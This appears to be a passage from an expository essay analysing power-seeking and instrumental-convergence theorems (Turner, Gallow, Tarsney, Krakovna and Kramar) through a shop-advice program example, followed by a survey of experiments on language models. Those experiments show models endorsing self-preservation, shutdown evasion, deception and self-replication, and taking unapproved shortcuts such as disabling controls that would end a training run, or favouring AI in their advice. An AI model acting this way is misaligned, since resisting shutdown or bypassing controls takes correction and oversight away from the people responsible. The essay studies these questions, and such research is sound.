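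In Pac-Man, the screen defines the states, but nothing comparable defines them for a shop. A planner's model has to describe a street full of people, and its designers or its training determine how much detail it includes. A commenter argued to Turner that if states included every physical detail of a deterministic world with reversible laws, one could generally work out all of an agent's past actions from any later state. The power-seeking tendency would then vanish, as it does when the owner files every plan she receives. Turner replied that an ordinary record, such as a security camera's, stops registering an agent's choices once the agent is dead, and that the goals people give to systems are much more structured than arbitrary functions of such records.

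For a recommended plan, outcomes should be counted separately only if the executor can bring them about and the objective can score them differently. A program that reads only the accounts can't distinguish a green shutter from a blue one, so the two count as one outcome. A program that scores written descriptions of the future could distinguish them, and its owner can check whether it does by changing the color in the description and running it again. This count depends on the program and its user, as Turner's reply requires, but it may be far smaller than the trillions of things a person can do by staying alive.

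### Staying open and taking over

Thorstad's remaining objection would apply even if the count were a good forecast. The theorems most directly support the claim that agents avoid shutdown, which Thorstad places late in the argument for catastrophe. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people can't turn off a system that is already trying to disempower them, but not why it started trying.

The theorems' definition of power doesn't fill this gap, since an agent might seek that kind of power to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. An agent may also strongly prefer to keep its options open, but that preference may not be strong enough to justify causing a catastrophe.

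The gap is wider for advice. A program that nearly always advises the baker not to close the shop is giving ordinary commercial advice. Whether that advice harms the baker depends on facts the count doesn't include.

### Drawing desires at random

Some philosophers have studied instrumental convergence using probabilities from the start. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are completely unknown, and uses a random variable for how well each possible world satisfies those desires. These variables have the same mean, are symmetric around it, and are independent. A world includes the agent's choice, so two different choices never lead to the same world.

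Under these assumptions, if the agent faces a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, some can be likelier than others to be best. If the random numbers also all have the same normal distribution, an act $A$ is more likely to be best the larger

$$\|P_A\| = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

is, where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. This quantity is 1 for an act with a certain result, and smaller for one whose probability is spread over many worlds. An act with many possible results has an expected value that averages many random numbers, so it is rarely extreme and rarely the highest. Random desires therefore favor acts that leave less to chance. The bias is limited, because with $n$ acts, each has a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$ of being best.

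For recommended plans, some of the chance comes from the reader. Suppose a program can recommend three plans. The owner would certainly follow two of them, and would follow the other half the time and otherwise keep trading. The uncertain plan is best with probability

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(1/3)}{2\pi} \approx 0.30,$$

and each of the others with probability 0.35. Random desires thus favor plans with a predictable response, which isn't the same as an obedient one. A plan she would certainly reject does as well as one she would certainly follow.

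That odd result arises because "kept trading after reading plan A" and "kept trading after reading plan B" are different worlds with unrelated values. For the same reason, a persuasive version of a plan is equally likely to be better or worse than the plain version. When values were assigned only to the six endings, the persuasive version was strictly better in five sixths of the assignments.

One critic of the draft called the independence assumption unrealistic, since people should expect similar worlds to have similar values. In discussing it, Gallow asked critics which distribution they would use instead, and said this one was the most natural available and a charitable way to interpret the thesis. For advice, the criticism seems right, because few objectives would value two identical years of trading differently just because a different plan had been rejected beforehand. But correcting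 the assumption requires deciding which worlds are similar, which takes some of the knowledge about desires that Gallow set out to do without.

When choices come in sequence and desires are random, acts that leave more choices for later are also more likely to be best. In Gallow's example game, the agent can take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting, so waiting is very likely to be best on the first day. The same reasoning applies to the shop, which has six complete plans, each with one certain ending and a 1/6 probability of being best. Expanding, staying and closing are therefore best with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the same as the proportions in the orbit count.

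Gallow derives this bias for agents that choose a whole plan and stick to it, like an owner who follows a printed plan exactly. Gallow also derives it for agents that choose again at each stage, taking into account what they will want later, like an owner who returns to the program every month.

An option that leaves more choices for later isn't necessarily safer. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can stop safely or play Russian roulette, with one chance in six of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Every plan except stopping immediately begins with a round of roulette, so other things being equal, an agent that sticks to its plan is much more likely to play than to stop. A program with random desires might recommend a risky loan that, if it didn't ruin the owner, would let her decide about another one next year.

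The remaining bias Gallow identifies is towards keeping one's present desires. For advice, this matters only if the owner will come back for more, since a program that prints one complete plan makes no later choices. Suppose the program recommends whether she should keep following it next month, when it could choose between two endings, or switch to a rival program that always chooses the same ending. Switching leads to one world, while staying leads to the better of two. If the three worlds have independent values from the same distribution, staying is best with probability 2/3.

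Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, and concludes that the biases that do exist give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. An outcome can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

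### Ranking options by power

Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes less about the distribution of objectives. Every assignment of values must be as likely as each of its permutations, no range of assignments can have zero probability, and the probability that all outcomes have the same value must be zero. The values need not be independent. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcome lotteries an agent can choose from, and proves several results about an agent with such a random objective:

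- If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, the agent is more likely to choose it.
- If it extends the other position's lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.
- If it offers only a permuted copy of the other's lotteries, perhaps with additions, the agent is at least as likely to choose it.

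The third result covers expanding and staying. The first result applies to compliance, because an adviser with a more compliant reader can produce every lottery available to one with a less compliant reader, and others too. A random objective is therefore more likely to favor higher compliance, though an objective that puts continued trading first gains nothing from higher compliance.

Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof uses two kinds of control, illustrated here with the shop's six endings. With the first, the owner can rule out any one ending, leaving the other five equally likely. With the second, she can raise the probability of any one ending to 3/8, leaving the other five at 1/8 each. The table shows how likely she is to be satisfied.

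| What would satisfy her | Rule out one ending | Favor one ending |
|---|---|---|
| Any ending except one | 1 | 7/8 |
| Only one ending | 1/5 | 3/8 |

People who are easy to please do better by ruling out the worst outcome, while people who are hard to please do better by favoring the best. Advisers hear from both types, such as a business owner who will consider anything except closing and another who wants only to sell to her neighbour. Tarsney's three conditions don't specify how common each type is, so they don't determine which kind of control a random agent will probably choose.

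The incompleteness matters less if an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any objective, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict best for agents with a good chance of getting such power. It would predict much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope to come close to absolute power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

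An adviser also needs the reader to follow her plans. If the reader does so with probability $p$, the adviser can't bring about any ending except her default with a probability above $p$. Near-absolute power for an adviser therefore requires an executor who can do almost anything and hardly ever refuses. The shop owner meets neither condition. An adviser whose plans a powerful government carried out automatically would be much closer to having such power.

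Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems will have random goals or that the argument for catastrophe succeeds, but thinks the exact probabilities aren't very important, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and each would accept any other topping that someone suggested. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly a matter of rivalry when people want different things and won't defer to one another, as when a shop owner and a baker both want the last empty unit on the street.

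## Planners that are not optimal

No real adviser compares every possible plan. A language model might draft five and return the one that scores best, or stop at the first that looks good enough. The counts for the shop have mostly assumed a program that always finds the top-ranked plan. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the majorities behind the tendency to recommend expansion also hold for many planners that don't, because the proofs require only that the planner's choice change in the right way when the objective changes.

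### Retargetable procedures

Let $f(B \mid \theta)$ be the probability that a decision procedure picks something in the set $B$ when its setting is $\theta$. The setting is usually an objective. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a permutation $\phi$ such that, for every setting $\theta$,

$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(A \mid \phi \cdot \theta) < f(B \mid \phi \cdot \theta).$$

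So whenever the procedure favors $A$, the same swap makes it favor $B$. This is enough to prove that at least as many settings in every orbit favor $B$ as favor $A$. For a stronger majority, there must be $n$ permutations that each have this effect. They must also turn allowed settings into allowed settings, and two different permutations must never produce the same setting, even from different starting points. The main theorem then says that in every orbit,

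$$\left|\{\theta' : f(B \mid \theta') > f(A \mid \theta')\}\right| \;\ge\; n \left|\{\theta' : f(A \mid \theta') > f(B \mid \theta')\}\right|.$$

A procedure can be retargetable without being good at anything, or even having an objective. Suppose the shop program has only a dial with six positions, and prints "close" at position 1 and "expand" at the other five. Exchanging position 1 with any other position turns closing into expanding, so the program is retargetable with $n = 5$. A program that prints "close" at every position isn't retargetable toward expansion, and Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure stubborn.

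Their results cover planners that choose the best option, planners that choose the worst, and planners that choose at random but favor better options. More generally, they cover any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected values of the options, provided that the larger set contains the necessary copies and the swaps leave the menu unchanged. If a sign error made the shop program always return the plan it should have ranked last, it would still recommend expanding in 360 of the 720 assignments, because the lowest value falls on one of the larger shop's endings as often as the highest does. A planner can fall outside the theorem if its choice depends on something other than expected value, such as how closely a plan resembles what accountants have recommended before.

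### Satisficers and best-of-k planners

Setting a modest target is an old idea for making optimizers safer. A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected value reaches some threshold. Suppose the six endings have the values 1 to 6 and the threshold is 5, so that two endings pass. Of the 720 ways to assign the values to the endings, expanding is more likely than closing in 432, less likely in 96, and equally likely in 192. The ratio of 432 to 96 is 4.5 to one, above the three to one the theorem guarantees.

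Another common method is to draw $k$ options at random and return the best. With six equally likely endings, the program finds the top one with probability $1 - (5/6)^k$. The table shows how often different planners recommend expanding, depending on whether one of the larger shop's endings has the top value. It averages over all ways of assigning the other values.

| How the program chooses | Top ending is in the larger shop | Top ending is elsewhere |
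|---|---|---|
| Always returns the best | 100% | 0% |
| Best of 10 random draws | 90% | 10% |
| At random from the top two | 70% | 30% |
| Best of 3 random draws | 65% | 35% |
| At random from the top three | 60% | 40% |
| At random from all six | 50% | 50% |

Each row averages 50%, since the top ending is in the larger shop in half the assignments. A worse planner recommends expansion just as often overall, but it gives some of that advice to owners whose objectives don't call for expansion instead of owners whose objectives do. If an owner wants above all to keep her small shop trading, an ideal planner would never advise her to expand, but a program that picks between the top two endings would do so 30% of the time.

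Turner's explanation is that a modest target only rules out plans that fall short of it. If most outcomes that meet the target require gaining power first, a random choice among them will usually require it too. This reasoning applies to an agent that picks an outcome at random and then pursues it competently, and it doesn't imply that acting at random is dangerous. A Pac-Man that navigates competently to a randomly chosen final state usually has to survive the first level, while one that moves at random soon runs into a ghost.

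The satisficer also gives a reason, missing from Wentworth's argument about curing cancer, to expect a planner to choose in proportion to the number of plans that work. In the example with one way to stay and sell the business and 99 ways to expand and sell it, a program that picks at random among written plans recommends expansion 99% of the time. Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer picks among outcome lotteries instead, so it would count the 99 renovations as one option unless the outcome included builders and wall colors.

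The word "tend" in these results can be misleading for planners that choose with graded probabilities. A commenter on the paper gave a numerical example that translates into a shop program with three settings:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Stay | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Expand | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Across the three settings, closing is more likely than staying in two, staying is more likely than expanding in two, and expanding is more likely than closing in two. These majorities form a cycle, so they don't produce a ranking of the three choices. The commenter suspected that the main results on power-seeking avoid such cycles, because one can restate them as comparisons of total probability over an orbit.

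### The adviser and the executor as one procedure

The theorem applies to anything that turns an objective into an outcome, so it can also apply to the program and the shop owner together. If the program prints plan $p$ with probability $g(p \mid u)$ under objective $u$, and the owner ends up in the set of outcomes $X$ with probability $h(X \mid p)$ after reading $p$, then the pair is the procedure

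$$f(X \mid u) = \sum_p g(p \mid u)\, h(X \mid p).$$

The owner's habits are now part of the procedure, just as a flaw in the program's search would be. The owner and the program together can be retargetable toward expansion only if some objective would lead her to expand. This condition is also nearly sufficient when the program ranks endings by value alone, but how willing she must be to expand depends on the comparison being made.

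Suppose the program always prints the plan with the highest-valued ending, and the owner is again reluctant only about expanding. She follows expansion plans with probability $c$ and otherwise keeps trading as before. If "closed" has the top value, swapping its value with that of "run the larger shop" makes the program recommend expansion. She then ends up in the larger shop with probability $c$ and closes with probability 0. So the pair is retargetable from closing to expanding for any positive $c$, and $n$ is still 3 when all three endings of expansion are available. If she would follow only one of the three expansion plans, $n$ falls to 1.

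Retargeting from staying to expanding is harder, because the owner's refusals count as staying. After the swap, she expands with probability $c$ and stays with probability $1-c$, so expansion is more likely only if $c$ is above 1/2. An owner who accepts 40% of plans to expand is not more likely to expand than to stay under any objective, though the program would still recommend expansion in 360 assignments.

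At $c = 1/100$, the theorem still correctly implies that the pair favors expanding over closing in three times as many assignments as the reverse. But in those assignments, the chance of expanding is 1% and the chance of closing is zero. The theorem counts assignments by which outcome is more likely, regardless of how likely that outcome is, so the compliance calculations are more informative about what would happen on the street.

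If she never expands, then $f(\text{Expand} \mid u) = 0$ for every objective, and the pair is stubborn even though the program alone is perfectly retargetable. If a person reliably refuses one kind of outcome, the theorem's conclusion about that outcome no longer holds, whatever the program ranks first. But she has to refuse every plan that leads there, including plans that don't mention it. An owner who rejects any plan to lease the unit next door might still agree to share its storeroom, then its counter, and finally its rent. The pair can then still reach the larger shop and may be retargetable toward it.

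The program can also be the part that can't be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, and changing the rewards for keys, swords and other items doesn't make it leave. But if an algorithm can explore three more rooms and stays in the first only because keys are worth more than swords, swapping those two rewards sends it out to get a sword.

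They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because much of an algorithm's usefulness comes from being able to do many tasks. When a program gives advice, this would improve only the program, not the owner who acts on it. A stronger program could find expansion plans that a weaker one misses, but the owner still has to be willing and able to carry them out.

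### Goals that fit the training

The shop program has so far worked from a written objective, but a system that learned from rewards may have picked up a goal that nobody specified. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what such a system would do in a situation unlike any in its training.

"Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents" assumes that a trained system learns a goal in the form of a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the system's behavior in training is the best possible. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were both compatible goals. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

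Suppose the system enters a new state where it can either shut down or continue, and training covered none of the states it can reach from there. Training then doesn't constrain the rewards of those states, so swapping them gives another compatible goal. If the original goal favors shutdown, Krakovna and Kramar swap the reward of the terminal state with that of a recurrent state, which the agent can keep returning to. In their model, the agent receives the terminal state's reward once and the recurrent state's reward repeatedly, so after the swap it does better by continuing.

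The proof requires the expected number of visits to the recurrent state, with later visits counting for less, to be above 1. If the agent arrives at step $d$ and then stays for good, that number is

$$\frac{\gamma^{d-1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Any positive $\gamma$ is enough for a state the agent can reach in one step, but $\gamma$ must be above 1/2 for a state two steps away and above about 0.72 for one five steps away. If $n$ recurrent states meet this requirement, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown. A higher $\gamma$ can increase $n$, which strengthens the guarantee.

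For an adviser, the example might be a program trained on advice to small shops. A user inherits a hotel and asks the program what to do with it. She can close the hotel for good, or keep it going in any of five ways that she could start next year and continue indefinitely. If her hotel is entirely new to the program, and she follows its advice, the theorem implies that at least 5/6 of the variants of any compatible goal favor keeping the hotel open. This result concerns the hotel's shutdown. To get a result about the program's own shutdown, we would have to suppose that she asks whether to keep using the program, and that its training left that question open too.

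Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions, several of which may not hold for advice. They assume that rewards are never negative, but a hotel can lose money every year. Closing it may then bring one large loss while staying open brings a smaller loss each year, and swapping the two values may leave closing as the better choice. They also assume that no training state is reachable from the new state, yet the owner could sell the hotel and go back to running a small shop. It is also a problem if shop owners in the training examples could have bought hotels, because a goal that puts a huge value on some hotel outcome might then make the advice they received wrong, so the goal wouldn't be compatible with training.

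The paper also assumes that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. This answers part of Thorstad's complaint that the theorems ignore designers' choices, because the designers' rewards now limit the set. But those choices only matter for situations that training covered. For the hotel, the forecast still depends on treating every permutation as equally likely. People who learned to give sensible advice about shops would probably apply some of what they learned to hotels, and a trained system might too.

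### Reward functions and internal objectives

In 2023, Turner went further than questioning these assumptions and disavowed the earlier work, on the grounds that reward functions are not goals. Turner argues that in many training methods, a reward acts more like a learning rate for each piece of data, strengthening whatever computation produced the rewarded behavior. Turner thinks the mistake of treating rewards as goals is severe in the paper on optimal policies and milder in the paper on retargetable procedures, which also discusses utility functions and learned policies.

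Ngo had objected to the focus on optimal policies years before. He argued that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, so it tells us little about systems that people can build. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in StarCraft, but he was confident that AlphaStar, a program that plays it well, would not take over the world. Turner replied that researchers have to understand the simple case before adding realistic complications, but later wrote that Ngo had been right and that not listening had been a serious error. Turner still thought the theorems showed something interesting, but about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", meaning the values a planner uses to compare predicted outcomes, described in terms of its own model of the world.

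This is a fair description of the shop program, and it is why the theorems fit explicit plan search better than they fit a trained policy. The program chooses by applying a known rule to six numbers that someone can permute, so one can check whether it is retargetable by reading the code. A trained policy has no such list of numbers. To test whether it is retargetable, one would have to retrain it with different rewards and see whether its behavior changed to match, which Turner has suggested trying in simulated environments. A system that only imitates human advisers isn't retargetable by a utility function, because it doesn't use one to choose.

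Many practical systems fall between these cases. A language model drafts plans, and a separate step scores them and returns the best. The scoring step has an objective that someone can permute, but the drafts come from a model with habits of its own, while Turner and Tadepalli's result for best-of-$k$ planners assumes that every option is equally likely to come up. Suppose the model drafts a plan to expand only once in a hundred tries, with the three endings of expansion equally likely. If "run the larger shop" has the top value, the probability that the system finds it is

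$$1 - \left(\tfrac{299}{300}\right)^k.$$

This is about 3% with 10 drafts and 96% with 1,000. With few drafts, the advice depends on what the model usually writes, so a model that usually writes cautious plans will give cautious advice. As the number of drafts grows, the advice depends more on the objective, and the system behaves much like the ideal planner. A developer who tests such a system with 10 drafts and then sells it with 1,000 could therefore see the tendency appear without having changed the model or the objective.

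It is harder to say what a language model is doing when it writes a single plan with no separate scoring step. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that people usually support claims about planning with success rates, another model's judgment, or a persuasive written rationale, none of which shows that an agent respects constraints at every step or recognizes an impossible goal. The paper found little evidence that prompting strategies or agent architectures make systems competent at planning. A model can still write excellent plans without comparing alternatives by their consequences, but then it may have no internal objective for the theorems to apply to.

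### Experiments on written answers

Several recent experiments measure how often language models propose or endorse the behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. Two of them use *InstrumentalEval*, a benchmark in which one language model grades another's written answers for signs of self-preservation, resource acquisition, deception and similar strategies. It has 76 tasks in six categories, including shutdown evasion, hacking and self-replication. The tested model only writes, like an adviser, although its role in many of the tasks is that of the one who would act.

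*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) follows OLMo-3-7B-Think through 16 stages of its later training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally received rewards for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o classified as showing instrumental reasoning.

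| Stage of training | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences | 38.2% |
| 200 steps of checkable rewards | 46.1% |
| 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first and last rows, 13 tasks stopped showing such reasoning and 3 started. In preliminary results for a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%. So training on checkable rewards first raised the rate and later brought it below where it started.

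The peak is the least certain figure. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final model's answers but only 55% of those from step 200. The fall is better supported, although the paper's abstract and body give slightly different p-values for it. Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether harmful-sounding wording in some tasks explained the pattern, and found it didn't.

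Small changes to the instructions can matter more than that training. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested the same 76 tasks with two different short endings. One encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other forbade deception, resisting shutdown, replication and similar behavior. The 30-billion-parameter Instruct version of Qwen3 proposed or endorsed instrumental strategies in 81.7% of its usable answers with the first ending and 2.8% with the second. The gap was smaller for the version without instruction training, which did so in 60.0% and 25.4% of its usable answers.

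Hoscilowicz changed the instructions about how to pursue a goal, whereas the theorems permute the goals themselves, so the difference between the two endings is not evidence of retargetability in the theorems' sense. If an adviser is told to keep control of resources and recommends doing so, that is evidence of obedience. Evidence of instrumental convergence would be an adviser recommending control of resources for most of the goals it is given, when nobody has mentioned resources. The low rate with the second ending does show that an instruction can make written advice much less power-seeking, whatever the tendency would have been without it.

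*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how often ten models took shortcuts when acting for themselves in seven office-like tasks on simulated computers. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget without approval or disabling the controls that were about to end a training run. Each task had eight versions, and every model tried each version three times. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline version, while stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect.

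This rate isn't comparable with the rates from written answers, because the tasks and scoring differ. Still, the effect of blocking the official route suggests that models turn to such shortcuts mainly when they have no other way to finish the task. This is relevant to advice, because a shop owner who asks for a plan to double her income while keeping her small shop exactly as it is may be creating the same kind of pressure.

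Other studies concern the adviser's own power by testing whether models favor AI in their recommendations. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for recommendations in several domains repeatedly put AI first. It also tests whether models estimate higher salaries for AI jobs by changing only the job's title. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design for business advice. The experimenters pose as an executive evaluating a new security technology, and vary whether the technology runs on the model that the adviser currently identifies as.

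Such a preference could lead a shop owner to hand more of her business to AI programs, which is one sense of a power-seeking plan. But the preference need not come from instrumental reasoning. A model trained on a lot of enthusiastic writing about AI might recommend it for every purpose, including those it doesn't serve. Separating the two explanations would require varying how useful AI is to the client's goal and checking whether the recommendation changes accordingly.

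None of these experiments tests the theorems directly. The theorems are proved mathematically, but whether a given adviser meets their conditions is an empirical question. Answering it would require a fixed set of plans with known outcomes and many permutations of the same objective. *InstrumentalEval* instead uses 76 different stories written to elicit the behavior, and its grader scores what an answer expresses without working out the plan's consequences. The answers go only to the grader, not to anyone who might carry them out.

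Researchers could use the shop as a test by giving a language model each of the 720 lists of values, with the endings described in plain words, and asking what the owner should do. A competent planner would recommend expanding for 360 of the lists. If a model did so for only 50, either it was planning badly or its training had biased it against recommending expansion, regardless of what the client wanted. Leaving out the values would show which objectives the model assumes by default. Researchers could then test the adviser and the executor together by giving the plans to volunteers who run simulated shops and recording which ending each shop reaches.
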